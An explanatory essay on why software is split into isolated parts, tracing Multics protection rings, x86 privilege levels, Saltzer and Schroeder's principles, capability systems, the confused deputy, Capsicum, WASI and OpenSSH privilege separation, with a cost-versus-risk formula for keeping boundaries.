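# Security isolation and damage containment as lasting reasons to split software

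## Why software is split, and how to tell whether a reason lasts

Software isolation means dividing a computer system into parts so that a fault or an intruder in one part cannot freely reach the rest. Web browsers keep each site's code away from the user's files, and cloud providers run the programs of rival companies on one machine without letting either read the other's data. Engineers also divide software for reasons other than security, and every division uses processor time or memory, or frustrates the people who work with it. When money gets short or users complain, engineers remove some divisions and keep others. Developers now also confine AI agents that write and run code to restricted environments, and nobody knows yet how many of those restrictions will remain after some years of pressure on cost and speed.

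### Boundaries and the cost of crossing them

Programmers divide nearly all code into functions and modules by convention, which alone does not stop an intruder. An attacker who exploits a memory bug in one function can often read anything the program holds in memory, because both sides of a function call belong to one protection domain, a set of running code that shares the same permissions. For security purposes, a boundary is a separation that some mechanism enforces.

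The most familiar boundary surrounds the process, a running program with its own memory. The kernel (the core of the operating system, which controls memory, devices and processes) keeps processes apart with help from the processor, so one process normally needs the kernel's help to exchange data with another. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor runs several virtual machines on one physical machine and keeps them separate. Engineers can also put two parts on separate physical machines, which then share only a network.

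The slowest of these crossings takes several hundred thousand times as long as the fastest. *ERIM* (Vahldiek-Oberwagner, Elnikety and colleagues, 2018), a paper on protecting secrets inside a single process, reports how many processor cycles a function call and some light forms of switching take. *Measuring Software Performance on Linux* (2018) gives figures for a full switch between processes. *Performance Numbers Worth Knowing*, an undated list for working programmers, gives network delays and puts one cycle at 0.4 nanoseconds. The machines and years differ, so only the orders of magnitude are worth comparing.

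| Crossing | Cycles | Time | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Function call (no boundary) | 8 | 3 nanoseconds | Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues |
| Simplest request to the kernel | 152 | 60 nanoseconds | Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues |
| Change of memory view with virtual-machine hardware | 332 | 130 nanoseconds | Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues |
| Switch between processes | 3,400 to about 30,000 | 1.4 to 12 microseconds | *Measuring Software Performance on Linux* |
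| Round trip to a machine in the same cloud zone | about 100,000 | 40 microseconds | *Performance Numbers Worth Knowing* |
| Round trip to a machine in another zone | about 2.5 million | 1 millisecond | *Performance Numbers Worth Knowing* |

The time lost to a process switch varies widely because it depends on how much data the program works on, so any estimate has to take that into account. Some of the time goes to the switch itself, when the processor saves one program's state, loads the other's, and usually discards its stored table of memory addresses. The rest is lost afterwards, when the resumed program has to fetch its data again because other programs have pushed it out of the processor's fast memory.

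The 332 cycles for virtual-machine hardware are a best case, in which the processor changes the view of memory without involving the hypervisor. They don't include starting the virtual machine. *Isolating Functions at the Hardware Limit with Virtines* (2021) found that creating an empty one is fairly quick, but booting a full operating system inside it takes far too long for a program that needs a quick answer. Networks have also become faster. Dean's older list, *Latency Comparison Numbers*, gives half a millisecond for a round trip inside one data center.

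Crossing time is also only part of the overhead, since the sender has to pack its data into a message and the receiver has to unpack it. Ghemawat, Grandl and colleagues, all at Google, measured the combined overhead in *Towards Modern Development of Cloud Applications* (2023). They sent 10,000 requests a second to a demonstration web shop made of eleven separate services. In its usual form, the shop used 78 processor cores and had a median response time of 5.47 milliseconds. When the services stayed separate but used a leaner message format and network protocol, it used 28 cores and the median fell to 2.66 milliseconds. With all eleven in one process, it used 9 cores and the median was 0.38 milliseconds.

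So of the 69 cores that merging saved, 50 had been used because the services communicated inefficiently across the boundaries, and 19 because the boundaries existed at all. The paper argues for merging, and a service that computes more per request would show a smaller gap. Still, an engineer who sees numbers like these will want to know what the boundaries are for.

### What the boundaries are for

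One reason to split software is least privilege, the rule that each part of a system gets only the permissions its task needs. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gave the rule its classic form and applied it to accidents and errors as well as attacks.

Sandboxing applies the same rule to code that nobody has reason to trust. A sandbox is a restricted environment that protects the rest of the system from whatever runs inside it. *Computer Security in the Real World* (Lampson, 2004) lists five defensive strategies: keep everybody out, keep the bad people out, let them in but limit what they can do, repair the damage, or catch and punish them. Sandboxing is the third, and it suits cases where the user wants the untrusted code to do something useful.

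Fault containment means that if a bug crashes one part, the others keep running. Engineers call the extent of the possible damage the blast radius. Independent scaling saves money because a company can run only as many copies of each part as its load requires, such as forty of its search service and two of its billing service, instead of forty copies of everything. A law or an industry standard can also be a reason to split software, if it requires a company to keep certain data separate or makes audits cheaper for companies that do.

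Team autonomy contrasts with all of these reasons. Separate programs let teams release new versions on their own schedules and force them to agree on clear interfaces. When Ghemawat and colleagues surveyed infrastructure teams at Google about why developers split their programs, the main answers were independent scaling, fault tolerance, clear interfaces and separate releases, but not security.

The paper's remedy fits the list. Developers would keep the divisions in the source code, and management software would assign the parts to processes according to how the program performs. This should work well for clear interfaces, because an interface in the source code gives most of the benefit and adds almost no overhead at run time. The paper concedes that some applications are too large for one team, or need separate release cycles, and will stay split. The remedy would not work for security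 without further rules, because a part that stores passwords and a part that reads files uploaded by strangers may well exchange many messages, and performance alone would favor putting them in the same process.

### Lasting and erosion

A boundary lasts if it stays on by default for years after people know its overhead and have a merged design available with less overhead. If nobody has measured the overhead, there has not yet been pressure to remove the boundary. If no merged design is available, for example because the program is too big for one machine, the boundary stays because there is no alternative. And a protection that only experts turn on does little for everyone else, however long it remains available.

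Erosion is the opposite and takes four forms. Engineers may remove the boundary and merge the parts. They may leave the mechanism in the processor or operating system but write software that doesn't use it. A vendor may ship the boundary switched off, so that only customers who seek it out get it. Or the boundary may be switched on, but people routinely bypass it. An opt-out is a setting or habit by which a user or operator removes or bypasses a boundary.

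Routine bypassing is the hardest form to detect because, as Lampson explains, granting too much access has no visible effect until an audit or an attack. When a system grants too little, somebody cannot get work done and complains the same day, so users ask only for more access. He cites a large company in which more than half of the database servers had a blank administrator password. Those servers all supported passwords, so an inventory of security features would have counted every one as protected.

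Erosion also requires an existing boundary, and most programs have few internal ones. Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2024) surveyed compartmentalized programs in *SoK* and found that compartmentalization was still not mainstream.

### Five questions

A boundary often serves several purposes at once, and the people who defend it may name whichever sounds best. Five questions help identify the purpose it is actually kept for.

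1. What does the boundary keep apart? Two customers who distrust each other are a different matter from two halves of one company's program.
2. What does it cost, and who pays? The cost may be a line in a cloud bill, a slower web page, or an engineer's afternoon.
3. Who suffers harm without it? Sometimes this is the party that pays, and often it is somebody who has never heard of the boundary.
4. Who can switch it off? A chip designer, a software vendor, a system administrator and an ordinary user face different temptations.
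5. What happened under pressure? Good intentions count for little here. The evidence is what people did once the cost was plain and a cheaper design was at hand.

### When a boundary pays for itself

Lampson describes practical security as a balance between the cost of protection and the risk of loss, where the risk is the cost of recovering from a loss multiplied by its probability. When the protection costs more than the risk, people do better to accept the occasional loss, as credit card companies do with fraud. For a boundary between two parts of a program the rule becomes:

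```
keep the boundary if   C < p × (L_merged − L_split)
```

Here C is the yearly cost of the boundary, p is the chance in any year that one part fails or an attacker compromises it, L_merged is the loss if the damage spreads through the whole program, and L_split is the loss if the boundary contains it. The rule assumes that the boundary changes the size of the loss but not p.

A hypothetical company runs 1,000 servers and keeps its customers' records in a separate process on each. Every server crosses the process boundary 100,000 times a second, and each crossing takes 2 microseconds. The crossings therefore use 0.2 seconds of processor time every second, or 20% of one core. Across 1,000 servers that is 200 cores, which at $200 per core per year costs $40,000 a year.

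Suppose a break-in costs $10 million without the boundary and $1 million with it. If the yearly chance of a break-in is 1%, the boundary is worth 1% of $9 million, or $90,000 a year, and the company keeps it. If the chance is 0.3%, it is worth $27,000 a year, and the company removes it.

The crossing overhead in this example is realistic. Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues cite an isolation technique that takes about 1 microsecond per switch, and they estimate nearly 10% overhead for a program that switches 100,000 times a second. With that overhead, the invented company would pay $20,000 a year and keep its boundary even at the lower risk.

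Fewer crossings would help just as much. A web server seldom needs its long-term signing keys, but it constantly uses its session keys, which encrypt the traffic of individual connections. The 1-microsecond technique can isolate the signing keys with little slowdown. When *ERIM* applied it to session keys, the server lost up to 65% of its throughput. Whether the slowdown is acceptable depends heavily on where in the program engineers draw the boundary.

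The least reliable term in the formula is p, the yearly chance of a break-in. The invented company breaks even when p is 0.44%, or one break-in in 225 years. No company can learn from its own history whether its true rate is one in 100 years or one in 333, though the decision depends on which it is. Outside evidence was poor when Lampson wrote, because most failures never became public and the security vendors who commented on the rest had strong reasons to exaggerate.

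So the company knows C from its monthly bill but has to guess p. Lampson thought that people judge from experience how much security they can do without. If so, each quiet year lowers the company's guess and a disaster raises it sharply, and the company can drop a boundary even though the danger has not changed. Independent scaling doesn't have this problem, because the company can see both its cost and its savings on the same bill.

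An average is also the wrong measure for a company that a $10 million loss would bankrupt. Such a company may sensibly pay more than $27,000 to avoid a 0.3% chance of ruin, just as households pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back.

All of this assumes that the party paying for the boundary also bears the loss. Suppose instead that $8 million of the $9 million loss the boundary would prevent falls on customers whose records the thieves misuse, and $1 million falls on the company. At a 1% risk, the boundary is still worth $90,000 to the company and its customers together, but only $10,000 to the company. Since the boundary costs $40,000, a company that considers only its own finances will remove it. To have a financial reason to keep it, the company would have to bear at least $4 million of the loss. A $3 million fine after a break-in would make up the difference, as would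 a contract requiring the company to compensate customers, or the prospect of losing enough of them.

The mismatch can also arise inside the company. Suppose the boundary makes a programmer wait ten minutes a day, while the employer bears the loss from a break-in. The employer may be much better off with the boundary, but the programmer is better off without it at almost any level of risk, and she gets to decide if she has the permissions to turn it off.

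## Multics protection rings and the unused privilege levels of x86

The boundary between an operating system and the programs it runs is among the oldest in computing, and nearly every computer on sale still has it. In the 1960s and 1970s, the designers of the Multics operating system went further and divided the machine into eight levels of privilege. Intel later built four levels into its x86 processors, but most operating systems for them use only two.

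MIT developed Multics with Honeywell and, until 1969, Bell Laboratories. The designers intended it as a "computer utility", a large machine shared by customers with different goals who answered to different authorities. In 1972 Schroeder and Saltzer described a processor for such a utility in *A Hardware Architecture for Implementing Protection Rings*. They wanted protection to add so little overhead that nobody would consider it when deciding how much protection to use.

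### How a ring works

A ring is a numbered privilege level. Ring 0 has the most privilege, and each ring has all the permissions of the rings with higher numbers. The Multics kernel ran in ring 0 and ordinary user programs ran in ring 4.

Multics kept programs and data in segments, blocks of memory with their own permissions. At every access the processor had to look up the segment's descriptor anyway, to find out where the segment was, so it could check permissions at the same time with little extra work. Each descriptor held three ring numbers, R1, R2 and R3, and separate flags for reading, writing and executing. Where the flags allowed it:

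- rings 0 to R1 could write to the segment;
- rings 0 to R2 could read it;
- rings R1 to R2 could run it as a program;
- rings R2 + 1 to R3 could call it, but only at its gates.

A gate is an approved entry point. Van Vleck, in *Glossary of Multics acronyms and terms*, gives some typical settings, known as ring brackets.

| Segment | R1, R2, R3 | Rings that can run it directly | Rings that can call it through a gate |
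| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gate into the kernel | 0, 0, 5 | 0 | 1 to 5 |
| Standard system command | 1, 5, 5 | 1 to 5 | None |
| A user's own program | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | None |

Ring 0 can't run the standard command because ring 1 may have permission to change it. If ring 0 ran an altered version, the changes would run with the kernel's full privileges.

When a program in ring 4 needs a kernel service, it calls a gate. The processor checks that ring 4 is within the permitted range and that the address is a gate, then switches to ring 0. Without the second check, the caller could jump past the instructions that examine its request. The return to ring 4 needs no gate, because the process only loses permissions when it returns.

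A caller can also misuse a legitimate service. Suppose a kernel routine writes the time of day to whatever address the caller supplies, and a user program supplies the address of the accounting records, which only ring 0 can change. The kernel does have permission to write there. To stop the trick, the 1972 design stored a ring number with every pointer and judged each access by an effective ring:

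```
effective ring = max(current ring,
                     ring number stored with each pointer used,
                     R1 of each segment that supplied part of the address)
```

The last term covers code in an outer ring that could have tampered with an address before it reached the kernel. In the example, the current ring is 0 but the pointer came from ring 4, so the effective ring is 4. The processor refuses the write because 4 is greater than the accounting records' R1 of 0.

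Each ring is protected from higher-numbered rings but not from lower-numbered ones, so two programs that distrust each other can't both be protected inside one user's process. Schroeder and Saltzer accepted this limit because a strict order needed little extra hardware and was easy to understand, which helped designers convince themselves that the protection was complete. To keep different users apart, Multics gave each one a separate process instead of relying on rings.

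### From software to hardware

The first Multics machine, the Honeywell 645, had only two modes, one for the kernel and one for everything else, so programmers simulated rings in software. They gave each process a separate descriptor table for every ring, and each crossing between rings interrupted the program so that the kernel could switch tables. The original design called for 64 rings, but the developers cut the number to eight in 1971, according to Karger and Schell's 1974 security evaluation for the US Air Force, reprinted in their *Thirty Years Later* (2002).

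At first, Multics didn't use even eight rings. According to Schroeder and Saltzer, the early system had two kernel rings and one user ring, and the developers temporarily merged the two kernel rings while they worked on making ring crossings faster. Merging them was easy because a program didn't have to be rewritten to run in another ring, which also made it easy to add a boundary.

Slow crossings also affected where programmers put new code. In the software that controlled typewriter terminals, only two jobs needed protection: copying data in and out of shared memory, and starting the device. But the code for these jobs was mixed with routine work such as converting character codes, so the whole package ran in ring 0. The paper describes the same pattern in file searches on many systems, where designers put the entire search inside the kernel because they assumed that a separate kernel call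 for each file would take too long. In both cases the boundary remained, but the privileged side grew because programmers added code there to avoid slow crossings.

A more dangerous shortcut involved the signaller, a routine that reported faults such as division by zero to the user's program. The signaller needed a privileged instruction, and by convention such code ran only in ring 0. Switching into ring 0 and back made fault handling so slow that the designers let the signaller run in the user's ring with its privileges intact. They thought this was safe because a caller could enter the routine at only one point.

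Karger and Schell found a way around that restriction. When the signaller received an invalid call, it jumped to an error routine at an address held in a register. The caller could set that register beforehand and make the processor jump to an instruction of the caller's choice with full privileges still in force. The evaluators found and confirmed the flaw with about two and a half hours of work and $20 of computer time. Somebody at Multics had proposed a special audit of privileged code in the user ring, but nobody carried it out.

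The next machine, the Honeywell 6180, had eight rings in hardware. A program could call an inner ring with the same instruction it used for any other call, and the kernel no longer had to step in. The processor also ignored special privileges outside ring 0, which made the signaller shortcut impossible.

Schroeder and Saltzer predicted that programmers would use more rings if crossing between them added little overhead, and to some extent they did. Van Vleck lists message storage and secure networking in ring 1, and the mail system, database manager and a bulletin board in ring 3. Some developers confined their users to ring 5. Rings 6 and 7 held very restricted programs that couldn't call the kernel directly. Schroeder and Saltzer had suggested that a teacher could run students' programs in ring 6 and a grading program in ring 4.

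Ring 0 remained large, at about 44,000 lines of code in 1974 according to Van Vleck's *B2 Security Evaluation*. Some of that code, including the dynamic linker, was there for efficiency. The linker connects a running program to the library routines it calls, and ring 0 never needed it. From 1975 Honeywell, MIT and the Air Force worked on a smaller kernel under the name Project Guardian, but none of that work reached the product. The prototypes looked likely to halve the kernel's size but would have slowed the system noticeably, and there weren't enough developers to solve the performance problems.

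The prediction was right about new subsystems, since fast ring crossings made it attractive to put a new mail system in its own ring. It was mostly wrong about old ones, because fast crossings did not reduce the work of disentangling code that already worked inside the kernel.

### What the security reviews found

The Air Force wanted to process Secret and Top Secret material on one machine, and Karger and Schell investigated whether Multics could keep the two apart. They tested the protection circuits of the Honeywell 645 for 1,100 operating hours and saw no random failures. However, they found a design error that let one precise arrangement of instructions bypass the permission check. Honeywell had introduced the error in a modification to MIT's machine and then made the same change at every other site.

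The evaluators needed about 257 hours of work and $1,560 of computer time to find several such flaws and write programs that exploited them. The new hardware in the 6180 blocked all the attacks they had reported on the 645, but a brief look at its software revealed new flaws. One let an ordinary user call functions meant for system administrators, and it took less than five hours to get from discovering it to a working attack.

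"Multics Security Evaluation: Vulnerability Analysis" (1974) found that Multics wasn't secure against a determined attacker, though it was significantly better than other commercial systems. The report concluded that, with some improvements, the Air Force could use Multics where every user had at least a Secret clearance, but that a much smaller kernel was essential for more open use. In August 1976 the Air Force ordered an end to its computer security work, including the kernel project.

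A second review began in 1982, when the US National Computer Security Center evaluated Multics for a B2 rating, the third-highest of its seven grades. The team found five flaws that each allowed an attacker to take over the system, though one evaluator, whose recollections Van Vleck collected, had been confident that they would find nothing serious. All five were coding errors that Honeywell could easily fix, and none was a fault in the design of the rings.

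The team also realized that the hardware check on pointers wasn't enough. A user's program could supply acceptable data, wait for the kernel to check it, and change it before the kernel used it. So the kernel had to copy the data into its own memory before checking it. Since software was already copying the data, it could also have checked the ring numbers, which removed some of the benefit of checking them in hardware.

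The rings held up reasonably well in both reviews. The weakness was the trusted computing base, the code and hardware that must work correctly for a boundary to hold. Rings can't protect a kernel from its own errors, so an attacker in ring 4 had to find only one mistake in tens of thousands of lines.

Multics received its rating in September 1985, and the manufacturer cancelled the system in June 1986. The last site shut down in 2000, and the rings were in use until then. Multics is therefore better evidence that users will accept such a boundary than that they will pay extra for it.

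Karger and Schell draw a related lesson from the labels for classified data that Honeywell added to Multics for the Air Force. Honeywell included them in the standard product for every customer, so Multics developers had to make their software work with them. Other manufacturers sold similar protections as options. Many developers didn't know about these options, and their programs often didn't work with them.

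### Four levels on x86, two in use

The x86 levels run from 0, the most privileged, to 3. As in Multics, they apply to segments. But x86 processors can also divide memory into pages, which are small blocks of fixed size, and a single bit in the page tables marks each page as belonging to either the user or the supervisor. Levels 0, 1 and 2 all count as the supervisor, and only level 3 counts as the user.

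This made the middle levels much less useful. If an operating system puts a device driver, the software that controls a piece of hardware, in level 1 to protect the kernel in level 0, the driver can still overwrite the kernel's memory, because the page tables treat both as supervisor code. To prevent this, the operating system must also set up restrictive segments, and few did. In 2002, Karger and Schell wrote that systems almost never used the segmentation features of x86, except for a few designed specifically for security, such as GEMSOS.

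Portability was also a reason, because Microsoft wanted Windows NT to run on several kinds of processor, some of which had only two privilege levels. A design that depended on four would have needed a different structure on those machines, so Windows used levels 0 and 3. Unix systems also used only two.

The third reason was speed. Drivers call the kernel often, and running them at an intermediate level would have turned many of those function calls into much slower switches between privilege levels.

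OS/2, IBM and Microsoft's operating system for PCs, was an exception. It still ran drivers at level 0 with the kernel, but it ran programs with permission to control devices directly at level 2 and nearly everything else at level 3. It left level 1 unused.

This separation eroded because a handful of operating system vendors chose not to use it. An ordinary user couldn't have moved a driver to level 1, and probably never knew it existed.

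### Where new boundaries appeared

Operating system vendors kept the boundary between levels 0 and 3 even though crossing it takes time, so the disuse of levels 1 and 2 does not show that security lost to speed. When hypervisors needed to control whole operating systems, processor makers added new privileged levels beneath the kernel instead of using the two idle ones, because a hypervisor needs more privilege than the kernels it manages, and those kernels expect to run at level 0.

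A better explanation is that vendors kept or added levels where there were clear reasons for distrust between the two sides. A kernel has to withstand any program a user may run, and a hypervisor may have to separate the systems of rival companies. Levels 1 and 2 would mostly have separated a kernel from drivers that the machine's owner had already chosen to trust. The history of small computers also fits this explanation. Karger and Schell recall that developers thought security mattered less on a single-user machine, and that the growth of the Internet proved them wrong.

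Trusted code can still fail, and its failures can do more damage inside the kernel. Early versions of Windows NT ran much of the code for drawing windows and text in a separate process, so drawing requests had to cross a process boundary. In version 4.0, released in 1996, Microsoft sped up drawing by moving that code into the kernel. As a result, a bug in the graphics code could corrupt the kernel's memory or give an attacker control of the machine.

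Security companies ran their products in the kernel because from there the products could watch every program and were harder for malware to switch off. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, because an error in kernel code stops the whole machine. Microsoft then began moving security products out of the kernel.

This only partly restores the boundary, because it covers other companies' security software but not the graphics code that Microsoft had moved into the kernel. The CrowdStrike outage also involved no attacker, so the immediate reason for the change was fault containment. Such a crash had been possible for as long as these products had run in the kernel. Microsoft acted after its customers had suffered the losses, as one would expect if years without an incident lead people to underestimate the risk.

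## Least privilege and capabilities, from 1975 to today's programs

Rings rank programs by trust, but a ranking can't express a permission such as writing to only one file in a directory. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder described a way to grant permissions one object at a time. They also listed eight principles for designing protection, because nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws. They meant the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

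### The 1975 principles

Five of the principles are mainly advice on building the mechanism:

- Economy of mechanism: keep the design small enough to inspect line by line, because normal use doesn't reveal errors that give unwanted access.
- Complete mediation: check every access to every object, and be skeptical of shortcuts that reuse the result of an earlier check.
- Open design: rely on secret keys or passwords, not on keeping the design secret.
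- Separation of privilege: where feasible, require two keys, which different people or programs can hold.
- Least common mechanism: share as little as possible between users, because information can leak through anything they share.

Least privilege, fail-safe defaults and psychological acceptability have more to do with whether people keep a boundary once they have it.

Least privilege limits damage and also leaves investigators with fewer programs to check if somebody misuses a permission. The principle helps designers decide where to put boundaries, but not when to stop adding them. Shostack points out in *The Security Principles of Saltzer and Schroeder* that two experts may apply such principles and get very different results. One may be satisfied when a program runs without administrator rights, while the other wants it in a sandbox.

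Fail-safe defaults mean that the system refuses access unless a rule permits it. Mistakes in the rules then tend to grant too little access. People notice this much sooner than they notice too much access, as Lampson also observed.

Psychological acceptability means that protection is easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly. They also make fewer mistakes when the settings match their idea of what they want to protect. In practice, this principle often conflicts with fail-safe defaults. A system that refuses access by default keeps interrupting people until someone has written all the rules, and the quickest way to stop the interruptions is to permit everything.

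Saltzer and Schroeder also considered rating a protection by the work needed to defeat it. This is easy to calculate for a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. A computer that tries a million a second gets through them in less than half a second. But many protections can be defeated only by finding a programming error, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take. This is one reason a company can only guess its yearly chance of a break-in.

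### Access lists and capabilities

Most operating systems keep an access list for each file, showing which users may read or write it. When a program asks for the file by name, the system checks which user is running the program. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and grants the right to use it. A program that presents a capability gets access regardless of which user is running it.

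Dennis and Van Horn (1965), in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*, worked out how programs could run side by side on one computer and share data safely. In their design, each process has a list of capabilities and can reach only the objects they refer to. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a simple way to keep programs from forging capabilities. An extra bit marks each word of memory that holds a capability, and ordinary programs can't set that bit.

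Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, compare the two approaches with a table of permissions like this one:

| User | Password file | Project file | Message of the day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice | read | write | none |
| Bob | read | none | read |
| Carol | read | write | read |

An access list is a column of the table, and a list of capabilities is a row. Miller and colleagues argue that the two approaches differ once the system is running, although many people have concluded that they are equivalent because the table is the same either way. The difference, they say, is in how permissions change, which the table leaves out. The owner of a file edits its access list, whereas in a capability system each program manages the permissions it holds.

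Access lists also need a name for everyone who might use a file. Administrators can keep track of people's accounts, which change slowly, but running programs start and stop constantly. So in practice the lists name people, and every program Alice starts gets all her permissions. With capabilities, two running copies of the same program can have different permissions.

### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a program with too many permissions. It happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

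Tymshare kept its compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code, in a directory called SYSX. The engineers wanted the compiler to record statistics in a file called STAT, so they gave it permission to write to any file in SYSX. The same directory held the company's billing information in a file called BILL. Customers could specify a file for the compiler's debugging output. One customer specified BILL, and the compiler overwrote the billing information.

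The operating system had confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write to BILL. The customer wasn't, but nothing in the request showed that the compiler was acting for the customer. The compiler had permissions from two sources and no way to specify which it was using.

The obvious fixes were inadequate. The compiler couldn't refuse to write in other directories, because customers had good reasons to send output there. Refusing to write to BILL wasn't enough, because SYSX held other sensitive files and might later hold more. Tymshare then added a system call that let a program choose between its own permissions and the customer's. But some programs needed more than two sets of permissions, and things other than files also needed protection. When Hardy last wrote down the rule for opening a file, it contained at least fourteen ANDs and ORs.

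With capabilities, the engineers would give the compiler a capability for STAT and nothing else in SYSX. The customer would supply a capability for the debugging output file. A customer who has no capability for BILL can't supply one, so the compiler never gets access to BILL and doesn't have to check any names.

Hardy was senior architect at Key Logic, the company behind KeyKOS, an operating system that used capabilities throughout. He reported that the company's capability systems performed very well and were usually smaller than equivalent systems with access lists, because capabilities replaced many special-purpose mechanisms. He was describing his own company's work, so these claims need some caution. He also warned that systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes had the disadvantages of both.

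EROS, a successor to KeyKOS, used capabilities for pages of memory, processes and a few kernel services. According to Shapiro (2004), its developers verified the design of the mechanism that confines programs, but not the code that implements it. seL4, a later kernel whose developers verified its code, also uses capabilities to control access.

Miller applied the idea to programming languages through a language called E and his doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition*. In an object-capability language, code can use an object only if it holds a reference to it, and can't invent references. A function that receives a reference to one file can change that file and nothing else on the disk. Marc Stiegler used E to build demonstration systems, including a web browser. KeyKOS, EROS and E never came into wide use, so they provide little evidence about whether such boundaries last under cost pressure.

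### Revocation and confinement

Many researchers doubted that capabilities could work at all, and Saltzer and Schroeder had described the main difficulties in 1975. Suppose Doe gives Smith a capability for a file and later remembers that the file contains something confidential. Doe can't take the capability back, because Smith may have stored a copy anywhere or passed copies to other people. To find out who has access, Doe would have to search the whole system for copies and for every way someone could reach one. With an access list, Doe would only have to read the list.

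The same paper offered remedies, such as a bit in the capability that forbids copying or a counter that limits how far the capability may spread. Redell had proposed giving Smith a reference to an intermediate object that refers to the file. When Doe destroys that object, everyone who reached the file through it loses access.

Miller and colleagues gave much the same answer nearly thirty years later, because many people still believed that capability systems can't revoke access. In their example, Alice wants Bob to have temporary access to a resource. She creates a forwarder that passes Bob's messages on to the resource and that she can switch off. After she switches it off, Bob still holds his capability for the forwarder, but it no longer gives him access to the resource. If he gave Ted a copy, that stops working too.

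The other common objection concerns confinement, which means letting a borrowed program use data without letting it release that data. Critics argued that any program could hand its capabilities to any other. Miller and colleagues reply that a program can send a capability only to a program it already has a capability to reach. If a borrowed program starts with no path to the outside, it can't create one. Paul Karger, who had earlier evaluated Multics for the Air Force, wrote in 1988 that capability systems were fundamentally unable to solve this problem. Miller and colleagues point out that he acknowledged in the same work that KeyKOS had solved it.

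In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro blame earlier analyses of such systems, which considered only who held which permission and left out what an intermediate program, such as a forwarder, does with the messages it receives.

The replies show that capability systems can revoke access and confine programs, but not that ordinary developers will manage to do it. For example, to revoke access later, Alice has to set up the forwarder in advance, because she can't recall a capability she has given out directly. In a mailing-list post with the paper's title, *Capability Myths Demolished*, in its subject line, Gutmann (2015) complains that carefully chosen examples and theoretical solutions can "demolish" all sorts of myths.

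Another participant in the discussion argued that auditing capabilities was impractical because it meant examining the running state of entire systems. Arcieri (2015) answered in *Do capabilities work?* that this was true only of an imaginary system without confinement or revocation. Forwarders only partly help with auditing. If Alice makes a separate forwarder for each recipient, she knows whom she gave access to, but not whether Bob passed his on to Ted.

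### Capsicum and WebAssembly

Unix programs have long used something close to capabilities. When a program opens a file, the kernel returns a file descriptor, a number that refers to the open file. Shapiro considers descriptors capabilities because a program can use one without naming the file again. But the program can still open any other file its user may open, so descriptors alone don't restrict it.

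Capsicum closes that second route. Researchers at Cambridge and Google presented it in 2010, and the FreeBSD operating system later included it. A program opens the files it needs and then enters capability mode, in which the kernel no longer lets it open files by their ordinary names. Neither the program nor any process it starts can leave this mode. This avoids much of the trouble Hardy saw in mixed systems, because the older mechanism stops working for that program. But the programmer has to work out in advance what the program and all its libraries will need. Developers proposed Capsicum for Linux, but it never became part of the standard kernel.

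The WebAssembly System Interface, or WASI, applies a similar approach to programs in WebAssembly, a portable format that began in web browsers. A WebAssembly program can't call the operating system directly and has to use functions that its host provides. With WASI, the host can give the program one directory, and the program can open files only inside that directory. Refusing all other access by default was easier than in Unix because few existing programs relied on it.

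### Privilege separation in OpenSSH

OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines, gets a similar benefit from ordinary Unix processes. Its server has to accept connections from strangers and needs administrator rights to log people in. When one process did both jobs, a bug in the code that read network messages could give a stranger control of the whole machine.

In 2002 the developers introduced privilege separation. An unprivileged process now handles the network connection until the user has logged in. It can't read the stored passwords or the server's private key. To have something checked, it sends a request to a small privileged process called the monitor, which accepts only certain requests at each stage of the login. For example, the monitor can check a password and return only yes or no. After a successful login, another process takes over with that user's permissions.

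Most of these requests occur during login, so the boundary adds little overhead to a long session. At first administrators could turn the separation off. The developers removed that setting in 2017, after the separation had been on by default for almost fifteen years. They have since divided the server into more parts.

There is also evidence that such boundaries stop attacks. Lefeuvre and colleagues cite bugs in OpenSSH and in slaacd, an OpenBSD program that configures network addresses. These bugs could have let an attacker run code, but the sandbox limited their effect. They report similar cases for the web server Nginx and for browsers.

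They also list ways around the boundaries in OpenSSH, Nginx, Firefox and Chrome. Typically, the privileged part doesn't properly check what it receives from the unprivileged part, so an attacker who controls the unprivileged part can turn the privileged one into a confused deputy. The separation also can't help when the bug is in the privileged part itself, as with a serious OpenSSH flaw that the security company Qualys disclosed in 2024.

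### How many programs are split

Lefeuvre and colleagues wanted to know why so few developers follow OpenSSH's example. They screened the titles of 9,083 conference papers from 2003 to 2023, selected 96, and added 115 other works from references and their own knowledge, for a total of 211. They compared this research with 61 programs in use. Most came from Debian, a large collection of Linux software, where they searched source code for terms related to privilege separation and checked the results by hand.

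By one estimate, fewer than 56 of 1,520 Debian applications with more than 1,000 installations each are compartmentalized, or less than 4%. The keyword search behind this estimate can miss programs that use other terms, but the true share would have to be many times higher for the practice to be common. The practice is also concentrated in a few places, with more than 40 of the 61 programs belonging to OpenBSD, the security-focused operating system whose developers also maintain OpenSSH.

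In nearly all 61 programs, developers chose the boundaries by hand and made no more than two or three protection domains. Only Firefox automated part of this work, using a research tool called RLBox to help isolate some of its libraries.

The survey's main explanation is that the work requires rare skills. Developers have to decide where to divide the program, check everything that crosses the boundary, and keep doing both as the program changes. Time and expertise seem to be enough, since among the 61 programs, those given boundaries later outnumber those that had them from the start.

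Strict policies can also stop programs from working. The survey cites a case in which OpenSSH failed because its sandbox blocked a kernel call it needed. Saltzer and Schroeder would have preferred this failure to a silent security hole, but administrators may disagree if it locks them out of a server.

Speed still influences which boundaries developers ship, and most of the deployed examples appeared in the 2000s, as hardware got faster. Mechanisms with less overhead are hard to adopt because nearly all these programs rely on fork, the Unix call that starts a new process with a copy of the old one's memory. To use a mechanism that works inside a single process, programmers would have to identify the data each part needs and copy it explicitly.

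Researchers have also concentrated on different problems from those practitioners face. Their automated tools split a program by sections of code, while web servers often use identical processes to keep clients apart. Most deployed designs help a program keep running after one part fails, but few research designs do. The deployed boundaries therefore contain faults as well as improve security, which would give their owners two reasons to keep them.

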